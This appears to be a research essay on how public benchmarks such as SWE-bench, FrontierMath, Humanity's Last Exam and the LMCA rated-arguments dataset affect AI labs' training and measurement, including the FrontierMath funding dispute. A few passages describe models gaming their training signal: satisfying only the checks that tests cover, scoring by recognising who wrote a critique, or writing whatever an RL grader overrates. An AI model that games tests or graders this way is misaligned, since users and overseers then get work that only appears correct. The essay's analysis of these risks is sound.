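A university group could run the smaller versions with public environments and an open model. Only a leading lab can run the experiment with a leading model and the lab's own collection, and it could publish the score differences without revealing what the collection contains.

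## New kinds of task as models to copy and as yardsticks

A public task set can change a lab's models even if the lab never trains on it. The lab may learn from it that a program can test some skill, and then order or generate thousands of similar tasks. The lab may also run successive versions of a model on the set to decide which version to develop further. A few hundred tasks can be enough for either purpose, so the cost of replacing them is a poor guide to their value.

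### How SWE-bench became a template

Earlier coding benchmarks mostly required short, isolated pieces of code. Jimenez and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023) from repairs that programmers had already made on GitHub. They used the written report of each fault, called an issue, as the prompt and the tests that came with the repair as the grader.

The team built its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, without having to write prompts or graders. They kept only accepted pull requests that resolved an issue, changed the test files and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), or about 2.5% of the pull requests collected.

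Other groups kept SWE-bench's format but changed the material. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, for interface faults shown in pictures, and for adding features. Training sets followed, including SWE-Gym, which closely matches SWE-bench but uses different projects so that a model can train on one set and be tested on the other (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*). SWE-smith's planted faults cover 128 GitHub projects, according to *Confucius Code Agent* (2025). In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues automated task collection for 20 programming languages. They used model judges to filter out bad tasks and checked those judges against human labels made for SWE-bench.

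| Task set | Released | Change from the original | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | – | 2,294 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Engineers checked each task | 500 |
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Meant for training | 2,438 |
| SWE-smith | 2025 | Planted faults | About 50,000 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | February 2026 | 20 languages, automated collection | 32,079 |
| Alibaba's collection | 2026 | A model writes the grading script | 807,693 |

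Suppliers sell tasks in the SWE-bench format. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, a catalogue for AI developers, advertises repository tasks as "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box". A lab that has the software to run SWE-bench can use these tasks immediately.

The most advanced buyers have since moved on to other kinds of task. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, technical chief Ege Erdil says that a year earlier builders could often just scrape public repositories and reuse their tests, but that models are now too good for that. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments increasingly include other tools programmers use, such as software for assigning and tracking work.

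The format also passed on a weakness. Programmers write tests to catch later breakages in their own code, and seldom to judge someone else's solution. Erdil argues that models trained on such tests learn to satisfy the checks they expect and neglect everything else. For example, a model might build a pop-up window that closes and loses the user's text if they select some of it by dragging the mouse and release the button just outside the window. Ordinary tests almost never check for this. Erdil offers observations rather than a controlled experiment, and Mechanize sells more carefully graded tasks. If Erdil is right, though, a popular format can affect how models write code in ways its makers never intended.

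### Terminal-Bench and its tools

Terminal-Bench tests work that people do by typing commands, such as compiling a program or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: a written instruction, an isolated copy of an operating system, a set of tests, and a solution that shows the task is possible. Terminal-Bench's makers also released Terminus 2, a program that lets any model attempt the tasks.

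Developers have used this format to produce training tasks in bulk. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA assembled about 490,000 samples, converting 226,000 from existing mathematics, coding and code-repair material and generating another 260,000. A DeepSeek model then worked through the tasks using the Terminus 2 software, and NVIDIA recorded its steps for training.

*Meta-Task* (2026) describes turning task writing into a Terminal-Bench task itself. The instruction specifies what kind of new task to write, the environment contains examples, and the tests check the result. Any agent that can attempt Terminal-Bench can therefore also write tasks in its format. *FACET* (2026) uses Harbor, a common format for packaging terminal tasks, running agents on them and collecting the attempts. Shared software like this lets a developer combine tasks from many sources without rebuilding its training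 system for each one.

### When someone else would have had the idea

Without SWE-bench, someone else would eventually have combined GitHub issues with the tests that came with their fixes, so SWE-bench should not be credited with all the training that labs have done on similar tasks. If someone else would have done this six months later, SWE-bench's counterfactual value as a template is six months' earlier access to such tasks, however many of them labs have built since.

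Simple ideas often occur to several people at about the same time. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) gives the example of chain of thought, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, but it didn't spread widely at first. Christiano attributes this to limited access to GPT-3 and to the method not yet working very well. The relevant date is therefore when labs would have acted on the idea, and a well-known benchmark with published scores could lead them to act sooner, even if the idea was not new.

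A delay in releasing SWE-bench would probably have had little effect on training. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, eleven months after SWE-bench. If another group had published the same format in the meantime, labs would still have had it when they began training on such tasks at scale. A delay would have affected measurement sooner. SWE-bench Verified came out a month before o1, and OpenAI later described it as a standard measure in releases of leading models.

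Labs might take longer to come up with a less obvious format themselves. Mechanize's GBA Eval gives a model 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The console always produces the same pictures from the same game and button presses, so a grader can compare the program's pictures with those from a perfect imitation. Most models only tested whether games started, and their programs failed once play began. A lab could apply the same method to other machines whose behaviour it can reproduce exactly.

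Such formats may be getting more expensive to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can finish within hours no longer make useful new benchmarks. New benchmarks have to drop at least one of those conditions, which takes more time and money. Some cheap ideas remain. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch also suggests borrowing existing human judgements, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. That can produce a good test, but a lab can't copy it for RL unless it automates the judging.

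### Why a good test can be worth more than a training task

Erdil says a lab has hundreds of internal versions for every model it releases. Staff try new training methods every day and need tests to tell which ones helped. Mechanize's staff say labs will pay more per task for these tests than for RL tasks. RL needs large numbers of varied tasks, while researchers can learn from far fewer test results but want them to be reliable. A lab also runs each task in a trusted test more often than a typical training task, so a bad one wastes more computing. Mechanize sells both kinds. In Barber and Denain's interviews, requests for RL tasks far outnumbered requests for benchmarks. That is compatible with Mechanize's account, because a lab can order fewer test tasks and still pay more for each.

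Repetition matters because the difference between two versions is usually small. If a benchmark has *n* problems, the model attempts each one *k* times and its average pass rate is *p*, the standard error (the typical random error in the score) is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nk}}$$

With 300 problems and a pass rate of 50%, one attempt per problem leaves an error of up to 2.9 percentage points, which is too large to detect a one-point improvement. With 32 attempts per problem, the error falls to 0.5 points or less. Erdil says labs often repeat each task dozens of times for this reason. Repetition doesn't help if every version of a model scores 0% or 100%, so a benchmark is useful for development only while it is neither too hard nor too easy.

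The counterfactual value of a yardstick depends on the decisions it improves:

$$V_{\text{measure}} = N \times (q_{\text{with}} - q_{\text{without}}) \times d$$

where *N* is the number of choices between two designs, *q*<sub>with</sub> is the share the lab gets right with the benchmark, *q*<sub>without</sub> is the share it would get right using its other tests, and *d* is the average gain from choosing the better design. Suppose a lab makes 200 such choices, each worth 0.05 points, and the benchmark raises the share it gets right from 70% to 72%. The benchmark is then worth 200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 points, or two days of progress for a lab that gains 0.1 points a day. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slightly better test could matter if many decisions depend on it. If the lab's own tests are just as good, the value is zero.

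### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over this kind of value began in January 2025. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, and a typical one would take a researcher several hours. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 and reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems. Most of the problems were kept private, according to press coverage, to stop AI companies from training on them.

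On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong called meemi drew attention to this in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and reported that Epoch had not actively told the contributing mathematicians about the funding. meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which can mean checking a model during development.

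Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, replied that OpenAI did have access to much of the benchmark but had a "verbal agreement" with Epoch not to train on it. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had not seen a separate held-out set, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set and had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score. Glazer personally believed the score was genuine.

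Epoch AI then published a formal account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 but not the solutions, so "unseen" had been too strong a description. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It acknowledged that many contributors had not known these details. The account confirms the funding, the access and the plan for a held-out set, but it does not mention a promise about training, for which the evidence is Besiroglu's comment.

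Several readers pointed out that an agreement not to train on the problems still let OpenAI use them to choose between models. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done this for o1 or o3. In a follow-up, meemi accepted that the rumour about validation might have been wrong, since OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3. But meemi still expected the benchmark to guide later models, and asked what else could make such a benchmark "incredibly valuable", as McAleese had called it.

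### Are hard benchmarks scarcer than training data?

One reader of meemi's post asked why access mattered when OpenAI already had a "vast sea of hard problems" to train on. The user plex replied that very good, very difficult benchmarks were "much more scarce and important for capabilities advancing than just training data". The critics worried mainly that OpenAI could test models on the problems whenever it liked. It could try small models with different designs, keep the better ones and repeat. If Epoch had kept the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned how good each model was, but too late to change it. Another commenter added that the mathematicians' written solutions might help OpenAI test methods for grading a model's reasoning step by step.

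In a related discussion, someone else doubted that this advantage was large. OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems as a validation set or hire mathematicians to write new ones. Either would probably take only a little longer.

A validation set taken from the training data is the cheaper substitute, but probably the worse one. It can show whether a model has merely memorised its training problems, but because its problems come from the same sources, it may not show whether the model can handle research mathematics of a different kind. If the lab has few research-level problems, setting some aside for validation also leaves fewer for training.

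Hiring mathematicians is a better substitute, but it takes money and time. One participant in the LessWrong thread used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. That may be too high, because the estimate assumed about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, and OpenAI commissioned less than a third as many. meemi thought the work had begun around September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a version from 26 November contained 180 problems and one from 28 February 2025 contained 290. If meemi is right about the start, a lab beginning from nothing might have needed about three months for a useful first version and six for the full set.

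Several things could have made it slower. According to meemi, some contributors would have refused to work on a project sponsored by an AI company, and others may have accepted lower pay because Epoch was a non-profit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The hard problems took months to write and well over a year to get right, which supports plex's view that high quality is scarce. The errors also mean that the benchmark OpenAI could use in early 2025 was less reliable than either side assumed.

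Another problem with the argument about small models is that they would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath when it came out, since even the best models solved less than 2% of it. Two designs that both score zero can't be ranked. At that time, the benchmark could help OpenAI compare versions of a strong reasoning model such as o3, but it was probably little use for comparing designs on small, cheap models. It would have become more useful for that as small models improved.

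OpenAI paid Epoch to hire mathematicians for FrontierMath. Without Epoch, it could have commissioned another organisation or recruited the mathematicians itself, probably with a delay of a few months at most. Any benefit from having FrontierMath those few months earlier would have depended on how good OpenAI's other tests were.

### Whom public benchmarks inform

If leading labs already have good private tests, a public benchmark mainly shows everyone else what AI can do. Christiano made a related argument in 2023, when the evaluation group ARC Evals was deciding how much to publish about its tests of AI agents. He argued that people who work with models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, so published results are more useful to outsiders, including policymakers. He thought better information could lead governments and developers to take more precautions, and that developers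 were already pushing so hard that further excitement would speed them up less. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

Some participants in the FrontierMath discussion reached a similar conclusion. One explained in detail how a benchmark could help OpenAI develop models, then said that FrontierMath was probably still worthwhile because it informed the world. Another participant, plex, disagreed, partly because Epoch was not combining its results with public warnings about the risks.

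Benchmarks answer questions that matter outside the labs. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes whether AI can do a whole job, how far other developers trail the leaders, and whether AI can carry out AI research. Outsiders can't inspect a lab's private tests, and a lab can choose which results to announce. An independent score is therefore useful to outsiders even if the lab learns nothing new from it. The score is less informative if developers prepare for the benchmark and neglect the ability it is meant to measure, a practice Epoch calls "benchmaxxing".

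But labs still have some need for outside benchmarks. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track risks from its own models, and it commissioned FrontierMath. It may have done some of this for publicity, since buyers and investors trust a familiar outside benchmark more than a company's private one. Even so, at least one leading lab thought its own tests were not enough for everything it wanted to do. Smaller developers have fewer private tests, so they need outside benchmarks more.

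For both kinds of lab, the first good benchmark for a skill should matter more than another one for a skill they already measure well. The public also learns the most from a first benchmark, so a group that wants to inform people without helping labs can't easily do so through its choice of which skill to test.

### From 2% to saturation

The best public evidence on how OpenAI used FrontierMath comes from comparing scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model. Tier 4 is a later and harder set of FrontierMath problems.

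| Part of FrontierMath | Solutions OpenAI had | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 of 290 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 of 48 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro had earlier solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch withheld. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it had, the models should have done noticeably better on those problems. The results therefore suggest that OpenAI kept the verbal agreement, though samples this small could hide a modest effect.

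The similar scores on the two groups of problems are weak evidence about the critics' main worry, that OpenAI may have used FrontierMath to find a better training method. Such a method would have improved the model at mathematics generally, including on the withheld problems, so the scores would still have been similar.

Google had no access to OpenAI's share of the problems, yet Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved only one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5 Pro, so exclusive access evidently didn't put OpenAI far ahead. This is weak evidence about whether access helped, because OpenAI might have been behind without it. Google may also have had equally good tests of its own, which would support the people who thought FrontierMath was replaceable.

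In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on Tier 4, up from GPT-5 Pro's 13% about a year earlier. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that the model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated. Corrections to the benchmark account for some of the rise, because a model can't be marked right on a problem with a wrong reference answer, but the improvement was still very large.

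OpenAI's progress on FrontierMath is consistent with both sides of the 2025 dispute. OpenAI may have used the benchmark to find better methods and so improved sooner, as critics argued, or it may have improved just as fast using other tests, with FrontierMath serving only to measure the progress. Nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI's models would have improved without it.

Results on other benchmarks make FrontierMath's influence even harder to isolate. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI reported that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which draws its tasks from the history of real repositories, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Epoch notes that scores on different subjects tend to rise together and offers two possible explanations. Labs may work on each subject separately,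 in which case a good test for each could matter a great deal. Or a single general ability may drive most of the gains, in which case a mathematics benchmark would probably have had less effect.

Tier 4 is saturated and no longer helps labs choose between the strongest models, but harder tests are already available. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and had a computer check the proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four AIs solved none. These results inform the public, but a lab could hardly use the test to choose between two slightly different versions of a model. One run on all 68 problems could cost up to $20,400, and both versions would probably score close to zero.

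Unlike public scores, a lab's own records could show how often a FrontierMath result changed a decision about a model, and whether the lab's private tests had already supported the same choice.

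## Expert judgement and the case of rated arguments

OpenAI could probably have hired mathematicians to write hard problems without Epoch's help. An outside group is harder to replace if its experts make judgements that a lab's contractors would get wrong, especially if nobody at the lab would notice. This could well happen in subjects such as philosophy, where no program can check an answer. But expert authorship doesn't guarantee quality, even in subjects where answers can be checked.

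### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes.

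FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports.

The organisers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers. Counting every question with at least one dissenting expert raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They estimated 15.4% for the whole benchmark. They argued that a single reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that supports an answer, and that some answers are hard to look up because they come from contributors' own experiments. This explains much of the gap between the two estimates, but experts in the organisers' own review still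 disputed about 18% of the answers in these subjects.

The organisers' selection method probably added to the errors. Contributors were to submit only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer passes that test easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 4% of the 70,000 had wrong reference answers that the models never matched, all 2,800 would get through and make up about 22% of the 13,000. The expert reviewers might not catch them, because they did not have to verify each solution in full.

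Alibaba later checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed each question, models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as written. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which produced another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected benchmark.

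A rich lab can hire experts to check and repair outsiders' work. But Alibaba repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on an answer. It left questions in the uncertain group if they depended on subjective conventions.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Researchers at Redwood Research have built Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset for questions that experts can't settle. It contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call these questions conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Nobody can look up the answer to a conceptual question, such as whether humans have free will, and there is no accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating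 arguments.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that the theory conflicts with strong moral intuitions, for instance about killing one person to save five, or that it has problems when the amount of well-being is infinite. Philosophers can't say for certain whether Alice is right, but they can still assess Bob's objections. The first is more central. The second is harder to dispute because it doesn't rest on intuition, but if Alice was talking only about finite cases, it hardly matters.

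Cooper and colleagues defend this approach by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Raters must still sometimes take a side on a disputed conclusion, as when a position depends on the existence of God and the critique simply denies it. The team found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant.

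### What the raters score

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing |
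| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength, which represents how much of the position the critique refutes. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. The product should be about the same either way, so the team compares models with humans on the product rather than on each score separately.

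The rubric also covers many awkward cases. For example, adding a bad argument to a good critique lowers the critique's score for correctness but usually not for strength. Pointing out that most philosophers reject a view earns no credit for strength.

One position in the dataset is that purely factual premises can lead to a moral conclusion, or in philosophers' terms, that "ought" can follow from "is". Its argument has two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises are meant to be factual, since the first reports a belief and the second is about whether beliefs are true.

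According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is wrong, though plausible, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks and would be true even if Bertie had no such duty. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

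Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a grader that checked only the conclusion could not distinguish them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad critique's mistaken point about the first premise and gave that critique a score of 0.9.

### Two versions and one main rater

The 2025 paper describes an early version of LMCA. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version and calls the critiques "arguments".

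| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques or arguments | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Number rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |

The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the early version. To find difficult critiques, the team had models write many and looked for those on which its best model judges disagreed.

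Cooper, a researcher at Redwood, has rated about 99% of the 1,461 arguments, and at least 782 of them have only one rating. Relying on one person helps keep the standard consistent, but a model trained on the ratings would also learn that person's mistakes.

The team has compared Cooper's ratings with other people's, and the detailed results are for the 2025 version. Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208.

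In a more thorough test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They worked independently, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only if they heard a good reason, not just because others disagreed.

| Ratings | Average distance from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
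| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favours the human raters because the final average is made up of their own scores. Still, their scores were fairly close to that average even before the discussion. The team acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that lacking money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that they are equally unfree. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while the three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. If only Cooper had rated it, a lab training on LMCA would have treated 0.35 as the right answer.

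Models wrote a disproportionate share of the dataset's weak critiques, while long critiques by the team are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique. This would matter more in training than in testing, because RL would reward the model for doing it.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team combined LMCA with two smaller benchmarks to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI).

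| Part | Weight | Items in the index | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 1,461 arguments | Whether a model rates arguments as the experts do |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 567 consistency checks | Whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together |
| DTBench | 20% | 407 multiple-choice questions | Whether a model can reason about unusual decision problems |

A consistency check in ACCoRD might compare a model's probability for A with a fresh copy's probability for A and B together. The second should not be higher. Models wrote nearly 14,000 consistency checks, and the team approved 567 by hand.

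DTBench covers situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do, such as when it deals with a copy of itself. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked all of them. Random guessing would get 40% right, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the team expects even a perfect judge to score about 85. The highest expected score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

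Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. DTBench, by contrast, was almost saturated, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of its questions correctly. The team loosely predicted that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later.

### Progress without known training on LMCA

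No lab has reported training a model on LMCA, its ratings have never been public, and scores began rising well before the September 2025 paper. LMCA is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the rise. Models became better at judging arguments because of other things the labs were doing.

Much of the improvement probably came from general progress. Epoch AI reports that its index of general capabilities has also risen linearly since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The labs may also have private data on arguments. In either case, they had other ways to improve this skill, so *G*<sub>displaced</sub>, the gain from whatever LMCA would replace, is not close to zero.

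An earlier result pointed the other way. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that having models reason at length before rating a critique made little difference. It slightly reduced the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly increased those of Claude Sonnet 4. Their best guess was that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, data such as LMCA would be hard to replace. The continued rise since then makes that less likely, though it doesn't show which part of the labs' training helped.

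The trend also limits how much time LMCA could save. If scores will approach the ceiling by about August 2027 anyway, training on LMCA in August 2026 would have saved a lab at most about a year on that measure, even if its model had reached the ceiling overnight. A model at the ceiling would only have matched these particular raters, which is not the same as being good at philosophy.

LMCA may still have training value. Models might have improved faster with it, and only an ablation could show by how much. The CRI also measures something more specific than general ability. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash beat their makers' other models on many benchmarks but not on the CRI, so targeted training might still raise scores on it.

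Cooper and colleagues hope that AI will do much of the work of reducing AI risk, including work on how to govern and align AI, and they want models to become good at this early relative to more dangerous abilities. Redwood might therefore value even a few months highly. A lab that cares only about how good its models eventually become would value the same few months less.

### What it would cost to replace the ratings

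Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes on average, so 2,140 ratings would take about 180 to 535 hours. If experts charge $100 to $300 an hour, the ratings would cost between $18,000 and $160,000.

This is a lower bound. Longer texts take more time, and the estimate leaves out finding or writing the positions and critiques, developing the rubric, rechecking doubtful ratings and discussing the arguments. If four raters discussed all 1,461 arguments at the pace of the 52-critique test, the meetings would take about 840 hours of their combined time.

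Even so, wages are a small obstacle. Ten times the upper estimate would be $1.6 million, which is within the range contractors would charge for the same number of ordinary tasks.

### Rubric, taste and priorities

The rubric was probably harder to produce than one would guess from the hours spent on it, because the team had to encounter difficult cases before it could write rules for them. But the 2025 paper includes the full rubric, so any lab can now give it to its own raters.

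Good raters are harder to copy. They have to notice mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and apply the same standard to the thousandth argument as to the first. A lab can test a contractor's code by running it, but it needs someone who already judges arguments well to tell whether a contractor does. Agreement between contractors wouldn't be enough, because they might all make the same plausible mistake. This is the main reason to think outside experts can supply something a lab would struggle to buy.

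Such people may not be very scarce. Six people with different views rated LMCA critiques, and their ratings mostly ended up close together. Philosophy teachers mark students' arguments for a living, and some of them could presumably learn the rubric. A lab with access to the 52 test critiques could ask ten philosophers to rate them, which would take about 40 to 130 hours in total. If their ratings were as close to the final averages as the Redwood raters' ratings were before discussion, a lab could probably replace Redwood's raters without much trouble. Redwood has not reported such a test.

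Any of the labs could afford to build a dataset like LMCA, but they may have other priorities. Developers start with the fields that earn the most money, and better judgement about free will attracts few customers. Cooper and colleagues add that current training methods depend on plentiful data and reliable feedback, both of which are hard to get for conceptual questions. If no lab was planning to build a similar dataset, LMCA could give them one years earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

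But a lab that wouldn't spend $160,000 on such ratings may not spend staff time and compute on free ones either. The lack of interest that makes LMCA hard to replace also lowers *p*, the chance that a lab uses it. An outside group can raise that chance by working with people inside a lab. Redwood's team, for example, developed the CRI with Anthropic. Two of the announcement's six authors work at Anthropic, and it appeared on the company's alignment research blog.

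### Access and known uses

Anyone who wants LMCA has to apply to Redwood through a form, so the dataset is not fully public. When the team first offered access, it did so for AI safety and related research and required applicants to read a data-sharing policy. It said it would usually consider only people or organisations it knew or could easily assess, and it was willing to share about 500 of its more than 1,000 rated critiques.

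Restricting access makes contamination less likely, so LMCA stays useful as a test for longer. It also gives the team some control over who trains on the data. But a lab without ties to Redwood can't just download the data and try it.

Besides training a model to reproduce the ratings, a lab with access could use them to build a grader for RL on writing arguments. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a position that already has three rated critiques, then give a second model the rubric and the rated critiques and ask it to rate the new one. They report that its ratings are fairly accurate. With the second model as the grader, a lab could use a few human ratings to grade many new arguments. But the first model might learn to write whatever the grader overrates, and nobody has shown that the ratings would stay accurate during RL.

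The documented outside use is for measurement. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models to avoid risky gambles, then used LMCA and DTBench to see how the training had affected other kinds of reasoning. It did not train on either dataset.

Anthropic could have trained on LMCA without saying so. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on the 2025 version, and an Anthropic model led the index in August 2026. This is very weak evidence that it did, because Anthropic's models also improved a great deal in general over that year.

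## Forecasting questions, which can be generated and checked

Rated arguments take a lot of work to produce because a person has to judge each one, whereas forecasts can be checked against events. If a model gives a 70% chance that a parliament will confirm a certain candidate by Thursday, anyone can check the news on Friday. A lab can write and check such questions as easily as an outside group can, so public questions should be easier to replace for forecasting than for any other epistemic skill.

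### Writing questions in bulk

People used to write most forecasting questions, either for prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders bet on events, or for forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden proposed having some models write questions about the next day's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and others read the newspaper and resolve the questions.

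Finnveden expected this to produce enough data to train models directly on short-range forecasts. Medium-range forecasts, of events one to twelve months away, would provide enough data to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Events more than a year away would provide no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning by what had worked at medium range. Finnveden worried most that the models of 2024 might not be good enough to make this easy.

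By late 2025, researchers were using language models to generate and check forecasting questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts from published news. One model reads an article and writes up to three questions, each with some background, a rule for settling it, a date and the answer. From a Guardian report, for example, the pipeline produced a question about who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with the answer Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model discards questions that the article doesn't settle, picks the best one and rewrites any text that reveals the answer. The team used this method to build OpenForesight, a public training set.

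| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts, from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Valid questions | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing revealed answers | 150,500 |
| After filtering by type of answer | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

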